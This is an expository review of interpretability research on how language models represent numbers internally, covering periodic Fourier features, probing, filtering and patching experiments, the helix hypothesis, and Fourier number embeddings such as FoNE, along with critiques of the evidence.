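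They divided the thousand numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the others. The probe had to choose among all thousand numbers, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. Its accuracy was near-perfect for almost every model. In the smallest Llama 3 model, which has about a billion parameters, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6%. When they gave the probe random vectors, or the real embeddings in shuffled order, its accuracy was zero. The probe's flexibility therefore can't explain the result, which depends on a regular relation between number and vector.

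A linear probe, a probe fitted to the logarithm of the number, and a probe that replaced the sines and cosines with the number's binary digits all did worse than the sinusoidal probe. The binary probe is the fairest comparison because it has the same structure as the sinusoidal one, although its ten binary digits give it fewer values to work with. The linear probe's failure doesn't rule out a linear component, because a linear probe counts as correct only if its output rounds to the right integer. Even the very straight line found in GPT-J was too imprecise for that.

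High accuracy also doesn't show which periods matter, since the probe can use slow waves as well as fast ones. Kadlčík and colleagues also computed the spectra, which are better evidence, and found that a few frequencies dominated in most of the models they studied.

OLMo 2 32B is the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, their spectrum is much less concentrated, and the sinusoidal probe does poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any other model tested except Phi 4, which made no errors. Accurate addition therefore does not require regular waves in the embedding table. OLMo 2 32B might still build waves in its first layers, but Kadlčík and colleagues probed only the embeddings.

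They also asked whether a model makes more mistakes with numbers that the probe misreads. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of the wrong additions involved such a number, but that figure means little without knowing how many numbers the probe misread. We can make the comparison for the small Llama model, whose addition problems used operands from 1 to 499. The number 4 is the only one in that range that the probe misread. It occurs in 0.4% of the possible problems but in 4.6% of the errors, about eleven times its share. Subtraction shows no such excess, with misread numbers occurring in 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors.

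A small intervention is consistent with the addition result. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe could read them, without changing the rest of the model. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This evidence is limited to four tokens in one small model, and most of the errors remained.

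### How alike are different models and layers?

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, by much of the same team, compares the models with one another. It computes how similar each number's vector is to every other number's within each model, then checks whether these patterns of similarity agree between models. The vectors themselves can't be compared entry by entry, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them. For every pair among eight models, the agreement was higher for numbers than for a thousand random word pieces that all the models share. The Phi models matched the others less closely.

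The paper also ranked the frequencies in each model's spectrum by strength. All eight models had the same 63 frequencies at the top, and the paper chose 63 because it was the highest cutoff with perfect agreement. Some of these are probably slow waves, which any gradual change with a number's size would produce. But even with only about 500 distinct frequencies in a transform of a thousand numbers, eight unrelated rankings would practically never share their top 63. The random word pieces showed no comparable agreement.

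The paper calls the representations "almost perfectly universal" and broadly interchangeable, but its experiments support a weaker sense of "interchangeable". They compare geometry and frequencies between models and move probes between the layers of one model, without inserting one model's number vectors into another. The study also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, which excludes OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

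Most earlier studies looked at numbers on their own or in bare formulas. This one took numbers from recipes, legal dates, diagnostic codes and word problems, and trained a new probe on the hidden vectors at each layer. The probe can describe the numbers only with single sine waves, and it learns each wave's frequency, phase and strength. It was more than 90% accurate on numbers held out from training in most of the cases tested, and most results below 80% came from a model's first or last layer. According to the paper, models spread the information in those layers over many features that also serve other words, while the middle layers concentrate it in a few.

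A probe trained on one layer of the small Llama model also worked on most other layers, again except the first and the last. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one came close to 100% accuracy on the missing layer when it was an intermediate one. Part of this persistence is almost automatic, because whatever the embedding adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The paper reached much the same conclusion by examining the parts of a layer. The attention output mostly breaks the wave pattern and the MLP restores a good part of it, but the residual stream contributes most to keeping it consistent.

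Probes trained on prose also worked on formulas, but probes trained on formulas did not work on prose. A finding from prompts like "27+48=" may therefore not describe how the same model handles the number in "27 grams of flour".

For numbers longer than one token, the vector at the last token also holds information about the earlier tokens. The sinusoidal probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

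Similar probes can recover the correct result of a calculation. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they did so more often when the model went on to answer correctly. For problems the model got wrong, the paper then pushed hidden vectors towards a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Later layers can evidently use such vectors. But the push requires knowing the right answer in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a poor wave pattern caused the mistakes.

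### Why a peak is not enough

The same peaks occur in systems that never do arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found them in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word vectors built largely from data on which words occur near each other. They also found the peaks without any model, by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of text and taking the Fourier transform of the counts. Presumably people write 50 and 200 more often than 47 and 203, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit. A peak in a model's embeddings might then reflect only how common each number is.

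To test for more than that, they trained a linear probe to predict n mod T, the remainder of n after division by T. A linear probe gives each class a weighted sum of the vector's entries and picks the class with the largest. They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A kappa of 0% means chance accuracy, and 100% means perfect accuracy. At T = 10, a kappa of 85% means getting about 87% of last digits right.

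One study compared a transformer with two recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a memory forward. The recurrent networks were Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, and an LSTM, a much older one. All three were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Their embeddings had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did the raw counts.

| | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 |
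|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| Token counts alone | yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its spectrum closely resembled that of the counts. This suggests to Fu and colleagues that its number embeddings capture little beyond how often each number appears. GloVe-like methods can do somewhat better. Word2vec, trained on the same text, reached a kappa of 29% at T = 10.

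Their Theorem 1 explains how this is possible. For a period T that divides N, it adds up the power of all waves that repeat every T numbers:

Φ_T = |F(1/T)|² + |F(2/T)|² + … + |F((T − 1)/T)|²

The theorem shows that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for the remainders to be linearly separable. Its first part states that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance. Its second part states that for any value of Φ_T and any positive margin, there are embeddings with at least that much power on which no linear probe beats chance by more than that margin.

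An identity from the proof clarifies both parts. If the numbers are grouped by their remainder modulo T, the mean squared distance of the T groups' average vectors from the overall average is exactly Φ_T/N. Power at period 10 therefore means that the average vectors for the ten final digits are not all the same. It gives no information about how far individual numbers such as 3, 13 and 23 are from their group's average, but a probe has to classify individual numbers.

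When Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide and no linear probe can separate the classes completely. Logistic regression, the type of linear probe that Fu and colleagues use, then stays at chance because its loss is lowest with all weights at zero. A threshold set by hand can do better. Suppose the number 0 sits at −3 on a line, 2, 4 and 6 sit at 1, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 sit at 0. The even and odd numbers both have an average position of 0, but a cut at 0.5 sorts seven of the eight correctly.

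For the second part, the proof uses an embedding that consists of a single value. Write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before n, and set

e(n) = A·r + B·m

With T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the number of tens. Let A = B = 1. The number 12 has r = 2 and m = 1, so e(12) = 3. The number 21 has r = 1 and m = 2, so e(21) = 3. The two numbers have different last digits but the same embedding, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart.

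An embedding can have a Fourier peak at period 10 even when a probe can barely recover the last digit from it. One example is e(n) = 0.1·n + 0.9·r, where r is the last digit of n. The second term repeats every ten numbers, and the average of e(n) rises by one with each successive last digit, so the peak is easy to see. But across the numbers from 0 to 999, e(n) takes only 109 different values, from 0 to 108. A probe has to give the same answer for all numbers that share a value, and no two of those numbers have the same last digit, so it can be right about at most one number per value. Its accuracy is therefore at most 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. Multiplying the embedding by a thousand makes the peak much larger, but 12 and 21 still share a value.

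The proof itself uses B larger than (T − 1)·A, so the numbers no longer coincide but lie along the line in their usual order, with their last digits cycling from 0 to 9. A linear probe with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten stretches, so it fails here too. For example, with A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is n. That embedding has power at period 10 but no peak that stands out from its neighbours, so A = B = 1 is the better example of a misleading spike.

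Real embeddings have many more entries (1,024 in these networks), and a probe can use any direction that separates the digits. Its success depends on the highest ratio, along any direction, of the variation between last-digit classes to the variation within them. This ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied 8,569 times as much in one direction as in another, and the periodic signal was lost in the directions with the most variation. Under the bounds Fu and colleagues derive, the ratio could differ by a factor of up to 77,000 between two embeddings with identical spectra and this much imbalance.

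They then added residual connections to the LSTM, which pass each layer's input to the next layer alongside its output. The imbalance fell to 1,048, and kappa rose from chance to 85% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 10. That fits the explanation, although residual connections also change other things about training.

Fu and colleagues include the earlier study of GPT-2-XL, which several of them co-wrote, among those that inferred too much from a spectrum. But that study didn't rely on spectra alone. GPT-2-XL and the other seven pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed all pass the stricter test. Three of those seven appear here beside GPT-2-XL.

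| κ (%) for n mod T | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 | 99.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Negative values mean performance slightly worse than guessing. Mamba is not a transformer, so the result doesn't depend on attention. The scores at T = 10 are also well above the 85% scored by the small transformer trained for the comparison.

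These scores still don't show that the digits lie on a circle, because a linear probe would do just as well if the ten digits formed ten tight clusters in no particular arrangement. A low score doesn't show that the information is missing, either. The sinusoidal probe can identify nearly every number exactly from the embeddings of Llama 3 models, and a number determines its remainder after division by 7. Llama-3-8B's embeddings therefore contain the remainder, but not in a form that a linear probe can recover.

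The results for 3 and 7 are harder to explain than those for 2, 5 and 10, because a number's last digit doesn't determine its remainder after division by 3 or 7. GPT-2-XL's embeddings don't separate numbers by their remainder after division by 3, while those of Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 do so almost perfectly. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, does fairly well even for 7. Larger or newer models seem to arrange numbers by more than their decimal digits.

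## Do models need the periodic components to add accurately?

Even if a probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding, the model may add without using that information. To test whether GPT-2-XL needs the periodic components, Zhou and colleagues removed them and checked which sums went wrong. They also tested whether a new network learns addition better when it starts with embeddings that contain these components.

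### Estimating the size and fixing the last digit

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on problems such as "Put together 15 and 93". Both operands were between 0 and 260, so that every answer is a single token. They used 27,400 problems for training and 3,420 for testing, and the model answered 99.74% of the test problems correctly, missing about nine. The whole set is about as large as the number of different pairs, counting 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 as one, so the model can't have learned many test answers from training problems with the same operands in reverse order.

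Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to follow an answer through the layers. This method multiplies the residual stream after an intermediate layer by the output vectors, as if it were already the final state. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number was seldom the right one but often within 10 of it, and later layers corrected the error. They take this as evidence that the model calculates its answer rather than simply retrieving it. However, the logit lens may understate the accuracy of earlier layers, because a layer can hold the exact answer in a form that the output vectors can't yet decode.

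Zhou and colleagues also applied the output vectors to each attention and MLP output separately, to measure how much each one adds to the logit of each number. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers raised the logits of numbers around 108, which they call approximation. Other outputs raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 after division by a particular number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 raised those of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 and 10. Nearly all attention outputs performed classification.

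A Fourier transform of these contributions, averaged over all test problems, had peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 for both attention and MLPs in the last 15 layers. Only the MLPs also had strong long-period components. The same peaks appeared when Zhou and colleagues wrote the problems in the form "15,93+", so they didn't depend on the wording. A copy of GPT-2-XL that they fine-tuned on multiplication had one more peak, near 3.3. That is the period missing from the embeddings' last-digit pattern, so the model's layers must have produced it.

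### A filter for waves

The peaks show that the model writes waves into its logits, and the next step was to take some of them out. Let x be the vector that an attention or MLP module adds to the residual stream, and let W be the matrix of output vectors for the numbers 0 to 520. Then W·x lists what x adds to the 521 logits. Multiplying by a Fourier matrix F turns this list into the strengths of the waves it contains, and a matrix B of zeros and ones keeps only the waves to be removed. The filter replaces x with the vector y that is closest to x and satisfies

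B · F · W · y = 0

In other words, y changes x as little as possible while contributing nothing to the unwanted waves. The solution is a projection. If u₁, …, uₘ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span all the directions affecting those waves, then

y = x − (u₁·x)u₁ − … − (uₘ·x)uₘ

For example, if x is (3, 4) and the only unwanted direction is (1, 0), the filter returns (0, 4).

The waves have periods of 520/k, and Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at k = 50. Waves with periods above 10.4 count as low-frequency, and the rest count as high-frequency. The high-frequency band includes the four peaks, at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but also 207 other frequencies, so the experiment tests the whole band rather than those four periods in particular.

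A more selective version of the filter kept just one wave in the outputs of attention and MLPs. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answers had the right parity 99.59% of the time. When the filter kept only the period-520 wave, the model got between 3% and 4% of the answers right, and its predictions formed a bell curve around the correct answer.

### What goes wrong without them

The main experiment applied the filter to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, or both.

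| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (low frequencies) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (high frequencies) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The accuracy without any filter was 99.7%. The MLPs' long waves and attention's short waves clearly matter most, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate while attention mainly classifies. (One sentence in their paper assigns the two roles to the wrong frequencies, but the table and the errors leave no doubt about which is meant.)

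The sizes of the errors are better evidence than the drops in accuracy, because general damage to the network would probably have produced wrong answers of every size. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long-period components from the MLPs, every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10, typically 10, 50 or 100. The last digit was still correct, but the size of the answer was wrong, so 108 might become 118. When they removed the short-period components from attention, every error was smaller than 6. The answers were still roughly the right size, but the last digit was often wrong, so 108 might become 107.

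The filter for short waves could lower accuracy by damaging the model generally, because it removes so much of each vector. At two directions per frequency, it removes about 420 of the 1,600 dimensions in each of GPT-2-XL's vectors, compared with about 100 for the long waves. The ideal control would remove equally many random directions. The MLP column is a partial substitute, because deleting the same 420 or so directions from all 48 MLP outputs lowered accuracy by less than two points.

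Attention and the MLPs divide the work less cleanly than the summary suggests. Removing the short waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by under 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. Either module can evidently make up for much of what the other loses. The two removals that look harmless also do some damage. Removing the short waves from the MLPs alone raises the error rate about sevenfold, from 0.26% to 1.9%.

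The 99.1% also needs a cautious reading, because attention must still be bringing the sizes of 15 and 93 to the last token after the filter has removed all its long waves. No other component can move them there. The filter changes only directions that affect the number logits, which leaves about two thirds of the 1,600 dimensions untouched. Attention can deliver the sizes in those dimensions, and the MLPs can then turn them into an estimate near 108. The table therefore measures only the part of each module's output that contributes directly to the answer. Later studies disagree over whether attention or the MLPs do the modular arithmetic.

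### Errors that are multiples of ten

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the same signature in models they had not fine-tuned. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) four solved examples before each problem, and gave three closed models only the problem.

| Model | Errors that are multiples of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |

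Only about a tenth of random wrong answers would differ from the right one by a multiple of 10, so these models get the last digit right more reliably than the rest of the number. That doesn't establish that they use periodic components, because any method that determines the last digit separately can produce the same pattern, including looking it up in a memorized table of the hundred sums of two digits. A pupil who adds column by column and forgets to carry, for example, also answers 65 to 27 + 48.

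For GPT-J and Phi-2, there is evidence besides the errors, since the Fourier transform of their attention and MLP outputs has peaks near the same four periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J tends to miss by exactly 10. For the closed models, the errors are the only evidence, so Zhou and colleagues present the role of Fourier features in these models as a hypothesis. They also give percentages without saying how many errors they are based on, and a model as good at short sums as GPT-4 may have made very few.

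### Learning to add with and without pretrained embeddings

The filtering experiment shows that a pretrained model with periodic components depends on them, but a model that never had them might add accurately without them. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same addition problems, for 500 passes through the data instead of the 50 they had used for fine-tuning. Neither the network's embeddings nor its logits had peaks at short periods. It got 94.44% of the test problems right, and all its errors were within 2 of the correct answer.

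This network gives the exact sum 94% of the time, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as merely approximating the sum. This suggests that a network can add quite accurately without short waves but makes more mistakes, in this case about 190 on the test set compared with nine for the fine-tuned model. OLMo 2 32B also has little of the wave pattern in its embeddings, yet it adds almost without error.

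The two versions of GPT-2-XL differ in every weight, however, not only in their periodic components. A second experiment narrowed down where the advantage of pretraining lies. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) from scratch, it reached a test accuracy of only 53.95%. They then gave it the pretrained model's token embeddings, kept these frozen, and trained all other weights from a random start again. The model learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy, with the same result for five random starts. The advantage of pretraining must therefore lie largely in the embeddings, because they were the only pretrained weights the model received.

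But pretrained embeddings encode size as well as periodic components, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples that 57 comes right after 56. In Zhou and colleagues' two-dimensional map of GPT-2's number embeddings, the numbers clustered by size and by whether they were multiples of 10. The embeddings also reflect how common each number is in text. GPT-2 uses one table for both its embeddings and its output vectors, so the small network also got a well-organized set of output vectors. Freezing the table may itself have helped, since it left the network fewer weights with which to memorize the training problems.

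To test how much the periodic components contribute to the gain, one could filter the short periods out of the pretrained embeddings, freeze the filtered embeddings, and see whether accuracy falls back towards 54%. Freezing random embeddings instead would show how much of the gain comes from freezing alone.

### Building the waves in

Researchers can also separate the periodic components from the rest of a pretrained embedding by constructing them by hand. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team as the earlier work, presents a design that does this, called Fourier Number Embedding, as an application of the earlier findings.

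FoNE replaces each number in the text, whatever its length, with a single number token. It writes the number's cosine and sine for the periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on into that token's vector, using two entries per digit. Decimal places get shorter periods, so 4.17 uses the periods 10, 1 and 0.1. For 108, the angles for the periods 10, 100 and 1,000 are 288°, 28.8° and 38.9°.

FoNE reads the answer one digit at a time. The network's final vector has a pair of entries for each digit. FoNE takes the dot product of each pair with the ten points for the digits 0 to 9 on a period-10 circle and chooses the digit with the largest result. To answer 108, the three pairs have to point towards 36° for the 1, 0° for the 0 and 288° for the 8. The input code differs because its period-100 circle encodes the last two digits together, and the network has to learn to extract the tens digit.

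Zhou and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes from random weights, using the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B. To reach 99% accuracy at adding six-digit numbers with three decimal places, a 38-million-parameter model needed 6,400 examples with Fourier number embeddings and 409,600, or 64 times as many, with ordinary number tokens. After training on the full datasets, the accuracies were closer, at least for addition.

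| Number code | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3's usual tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

xVal is an earlier design that multiplies one learned vector by the number's value, which amounts to a linear component and nothing else. Like the straight line fitted to GPT-J's vectors, it is too imprecise for exact answers.

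The comparison with the other two codes is harder to interpret, because FoNE doesn't only add waves. It also gathers each number into one token and predicts all the digits of the answer at once. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues separated these effects with a control experiment that put the digits themselves into the vector, without waves, so that 567 became the entries 5, 6 and 7. The best control network got 99.3% of decimal additions right after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE did better after six. Waves were therefore not necessary for high accuracy even here, but they made learning faster and removed the last errors.

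Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to layer normalization, a step in transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size. In the plain code, the vectors for 888,888 and 999,999 point in the same direction and differ only in length, and rescaling removes that difference. The network often confused 8 with 9. On a circle, the angle encodes the digit, so rescaling preserves it.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the periods. Using only circles based on 5 reduced accuracy on decimal addition to 1.5%, because 2 and 7 have the same position on the circle with period 5. That drop follows from the missing information, so it is little evidence about learning. Adding circles based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made practically no difference, which is more interesting because pretrained models do have strong waves with periods 2 and 5. They suggest that these waves make the representation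 more robust, but their experiment didn't test this.

For very long numbers, FoNE divides the digits into groups of five and encodes each group separately. An 8-layer transformer trained on 60-digit addition averaged 97.42% accuracy across different lengths in a single forward pass. Because the network was trained on long numbers, this result shows that it can learn to add them but doesn't test whether it can add numbers longer than those in training.

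### Criticism and later tests of FoNE

The most direct criticism concerns multiplication. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) list nine properties that a good number code should have. They credit FoNE with eight, but not with the ninth, which is that the network can learn all the basic operations on it. Addition can treat each circle separately, but they argue that multiplication needs several circles of each operand to compute each circle of the product, and that the whole computation is as complex as multiplying two polynomials.

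A small reading error can affect a product much more than a sum. If a network reads one operand from its circle as 48.3 instead of 48, the sum is off by 0.3, but the product with 27 is off by 8.1. FoNE still scores 98.56% on products of up to eight digits, so high accuracy is possible at that length. Kreitner and colleagues are concerned with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Their design, BitTokens, uses the binary format in which computers store decimal fractions. They report that small language models learn the basic operations almost perfectly with it, which would make it another accurate code without sines or cosines. *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, by Hwang, Bae and Lee, keeps the waves but gives them prime periods, so that a network can do modular arithmetic by selecting the right circle.

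Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) come closest to an independent test in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on addition, with and without a number encoding modeled on FoNE, then tested them on operands longer than any in training.

| Model and input | Longest operand in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
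|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, text only | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small, number code | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, text only | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number code | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, text only | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number code | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |

The number code helps in every model, most of all just beyond the training range, but accuracy collapses on operands further outside it. For Qwen3-0.6B, Barman and colleagues had more success on longer operands with a method that has no periodic components and only marks which digits belong in the same column. It reached 34.2% accuracy on operands three or four digits longer than those in training.

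These experiments don't isolate the effect of the periodic components either. The number encoding also included the number's logarithm, and GPT-2 small received operands with their digits already sorted into columns. The two larger models had extra training objectives for features such as carries. The longest period was 10¹² by default, so the first eight digits of a 20-digit operand had no periodic components of their own.

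Barman and colleagues also trained a linear probe to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's hidden state just before the answer. Its accuracy was 12.7% in the model trained on text alone, barely above guessing, and 84.8% in the model with the number code and the extra objectives. They conclude that better internal access to numerical information isn't enough for a model to extend addition to longer numbers. The text-only model still got 94.4% of sums within its training range right, but this is only weak evidence that it adds accurately without computing the last digit on a circle. It writes a long answer from the front, in tokens of up to three digits, so it didn't need the last digit yet at the point that was probed. A probe just before the final token of the answer would be a fairer test.

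## Is the number shape a helix, and does the model rely on it?

Filtering out a model's waves can show that the model needs them, but not how much of a number's vector they account for. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced an operand's whole vector with one computed from a short formula, the generalized helix, and measured how well the model still produced the right answer. They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated the main test in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without training any of the models further.

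There are two simpler alternatives to the helix. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) notes that Levy and Geva described numbers as lying on circles, while Zhu and colleagues described them as lying on a line. The helix combines both descriptions, so anyone arguing for it has to show that the formula works and that it needs both the circles and the line.

### Fitting the formula

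Both operands again run from 0 to 99. The patching experiments use only problems that the model solves, so they describe successful additions.

These models process text from left to right, so the vector at the first operand can't depend on the second. Each layer therefore has 100 different vectors for the first operand, one per number. Kantamneni and Tegmark first simplified these vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 100 directions and described each vector by its coordinates along them. A hundred vectors can't vary in more than 99 directions, so PCA loses no information and only makes the next step smaller.

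They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best turns a number's nine basis values into its 100 coordinates. Finally, they reversed the PCA to get back to the model's 4,096 dimensions. The result is the matrix C in the helix formula. For 27, the basis values with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 are

B(27) = (27, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.13, 0.99)

Multiplying this list by C gives the fitted vector for 27. Only C, which is the same for all hundred numbers, comes from the model.

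Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the fit at every layer and with every combination of one to four of these periods. For each number of periods, they kept the combination that restored the answer best on average across the layers. In Pythia, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100.

### Patching in the fitted vector

In the earlier patching example, the model runs 31+48= with a vector for 27 replacing the one at the token 31, and the rise in the logit of 75 measures the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the real vector for 27 with the helix's fitted vector and several alternatives. The table gives the average results for GPT-J, with each kind of patch applied at the layer where it worked best.

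| Vector inserted at the first operand | Rise in the correct logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 7.21 | 86% |
| The same circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 | 37% |

PCA is a strong baseline because nine principal components capture at least as much of the variation among the vectors as any other nine-dimensional approximation, including the helix. The helix still restores more of the answer, so the variation it keeps must matter more for addition.

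The polynomial indicates how well a smooth function of a number's size can perform. A degree-nine polynomial can change direction at most eight times. From 0 to 99, it can follow a straight line or one slow wave almost perfectly, but it can't follow a wave of period 10, which changes direction about twenty times. The gap between 3.09 and 7.21 is therefore good evidence that the short periods account for much of the helix's effect.

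The helix also leaves 14% of the effect unexplained. Other periods, such as 20 and 50, or information that isn't periodic might account for some of that. Fits to GPT-J's raw embeddings did much worse than fits to the vectors after the first layer, so that layer evidently does something important to the numbers before the model adds them.

### Could the fit be an accident?

The formula has so many terms that the regression would explain about 8% of the vectors' variation by chance, even if the vectors had nothing to do with the size of the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore shuffled the numbers, so that the vector for 27 might be labeled 81, and fitted the helix again. The shuffled helix had no causal effect.

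This control also shows that the rise in the logit of 75 in the main experiment comes from what the fitted vector adds, not merely from the loss of evidence for 79 when the patch removes the vector for 31. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers gives nearly the same average vector for every number, so patching it in removes that evidence too, but it had no effect.

In another control, they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the remaining 20%. The helix and the circles still outperformed PCA. Results were similar at the second operand, where the prompts in each pair differ in b instead of a.

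These tests show that the helix is nearly sufficient for addition. GPT-J also needs the directions that contain it. Deleting them from the operand's vector, while leaving more than 4,000 other dimensions intact, hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector. GPT-J therefore depends on a very small part of the operand's vector when it adds. But the deletion can't show what shape the numbers form there, because it would do the same damage if they formed some other curve in the same directions.

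Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the shape is continuous. They fitted a helix with the single period 100 to all numbers except those ending in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 into the same space. Each landed roughly where it belonged. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. In a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni explains that the test follows a criterion from the interpretability researchers Olah and Jermyn, who count continuity as evidence for a real multidimensional feature rather than a set of unrelated points.

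The experiment shows that GPT-J arranges numbers smoothly by size. It is weaker evidence for a helix, because it left out the short periods and almost any smooth code for size would also put 93 in the low nineties.

The patching results also held in Pythia and Llama, where the helix and the circles did better than the other fits for most numbers of periods, so all three models seem to use much the same kind of representation at the operands. But at the equals sign, a helix for the sum fits Llama considerably worse than it fits GPT-J and Pythia.

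### A helix or several circles?

The evidence is stronger for the circles than for the line. Removing the line from the formula lowers the restored logit only from 7.21 to 6.83, less than 5% of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude from this that addition relies mostly on the Fourier features. They give no error margins for these averages, so it is hard to say how reliable the difference is.

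They added the line for a more general reason. According to Subhash Kantamneni, it wasn't clear how a model could use periodic features alone to decide which of two numbers is greater. The position of GPT-J's number vectors along their main direction of variation also rises almost linearly from 0 to 99. These are sensible reasons to include a line, but they don't show that addition uses it.

The small drop from 7.21 to 6.83 doesn't show that the line is unimportant either, because the circle terms can reproduce much of it. Between 0 and 99, the sine with period 100 rises until 25, falls until 75 and rises again. Because it falls over half the range, its correlation with the number is −0.78. A regression on all the circle terms together explains 62% of the line's variance, so the version "without the line" still contains most of it.

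The same overlap casts doubt on the largest circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the columns of C, most were close to perpendicular, as they should be if each circle has its own plane and the line has its own axis. The exception was the column for the sine with period 100, which points in a similar direction to the line's column. This would happen if GPT-J recorded size along a single, slightly curved path. The regression would fit that curve as a straight line plus some of the period-100 sine, even though the model had no separate circle with that period.

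Kantamneni and Tegmark also chose the period of 100 partly because they assumed the model would follow base ten. They compared it with periods of 2, 5 and 10 but did not report trying 90, 120 or 200. Because the operands stop at 99, any of those three might do nearly as well when combined with a linear term.

Feucht and colleagues tested the period better, though for the sum instead of the operands. They trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 on Llama's vectors at the equals sign, using operands from 1 to 100. They could reliably recover only periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The sums go up to 200, so a wave of period 100 completes about two full cycles, which a line can't fit. Llama therefore probably has a real wave of period 100 for sums.

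They also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours by moving only the circle components at that position, without changing a linear component. However, they had to make the circle components ten times as large as normal, and they suggest that the circles alone may not fully override what the later layers compute.

The distances between numbers suggest that GPT-J uses something besides the four circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the vectors for two numbers below 100 move further apart as the difference between the numbers grows, though less than proportionally. If GPT-J used only waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, then 99 would be as close to 0 as 1 is, because 100 is a multiple of all four periods and would land on the same point as 0. A line would explain the growing distance. So would a wave with a period much longer than 100, because only part of its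 cycle would fit between 0 and 99.

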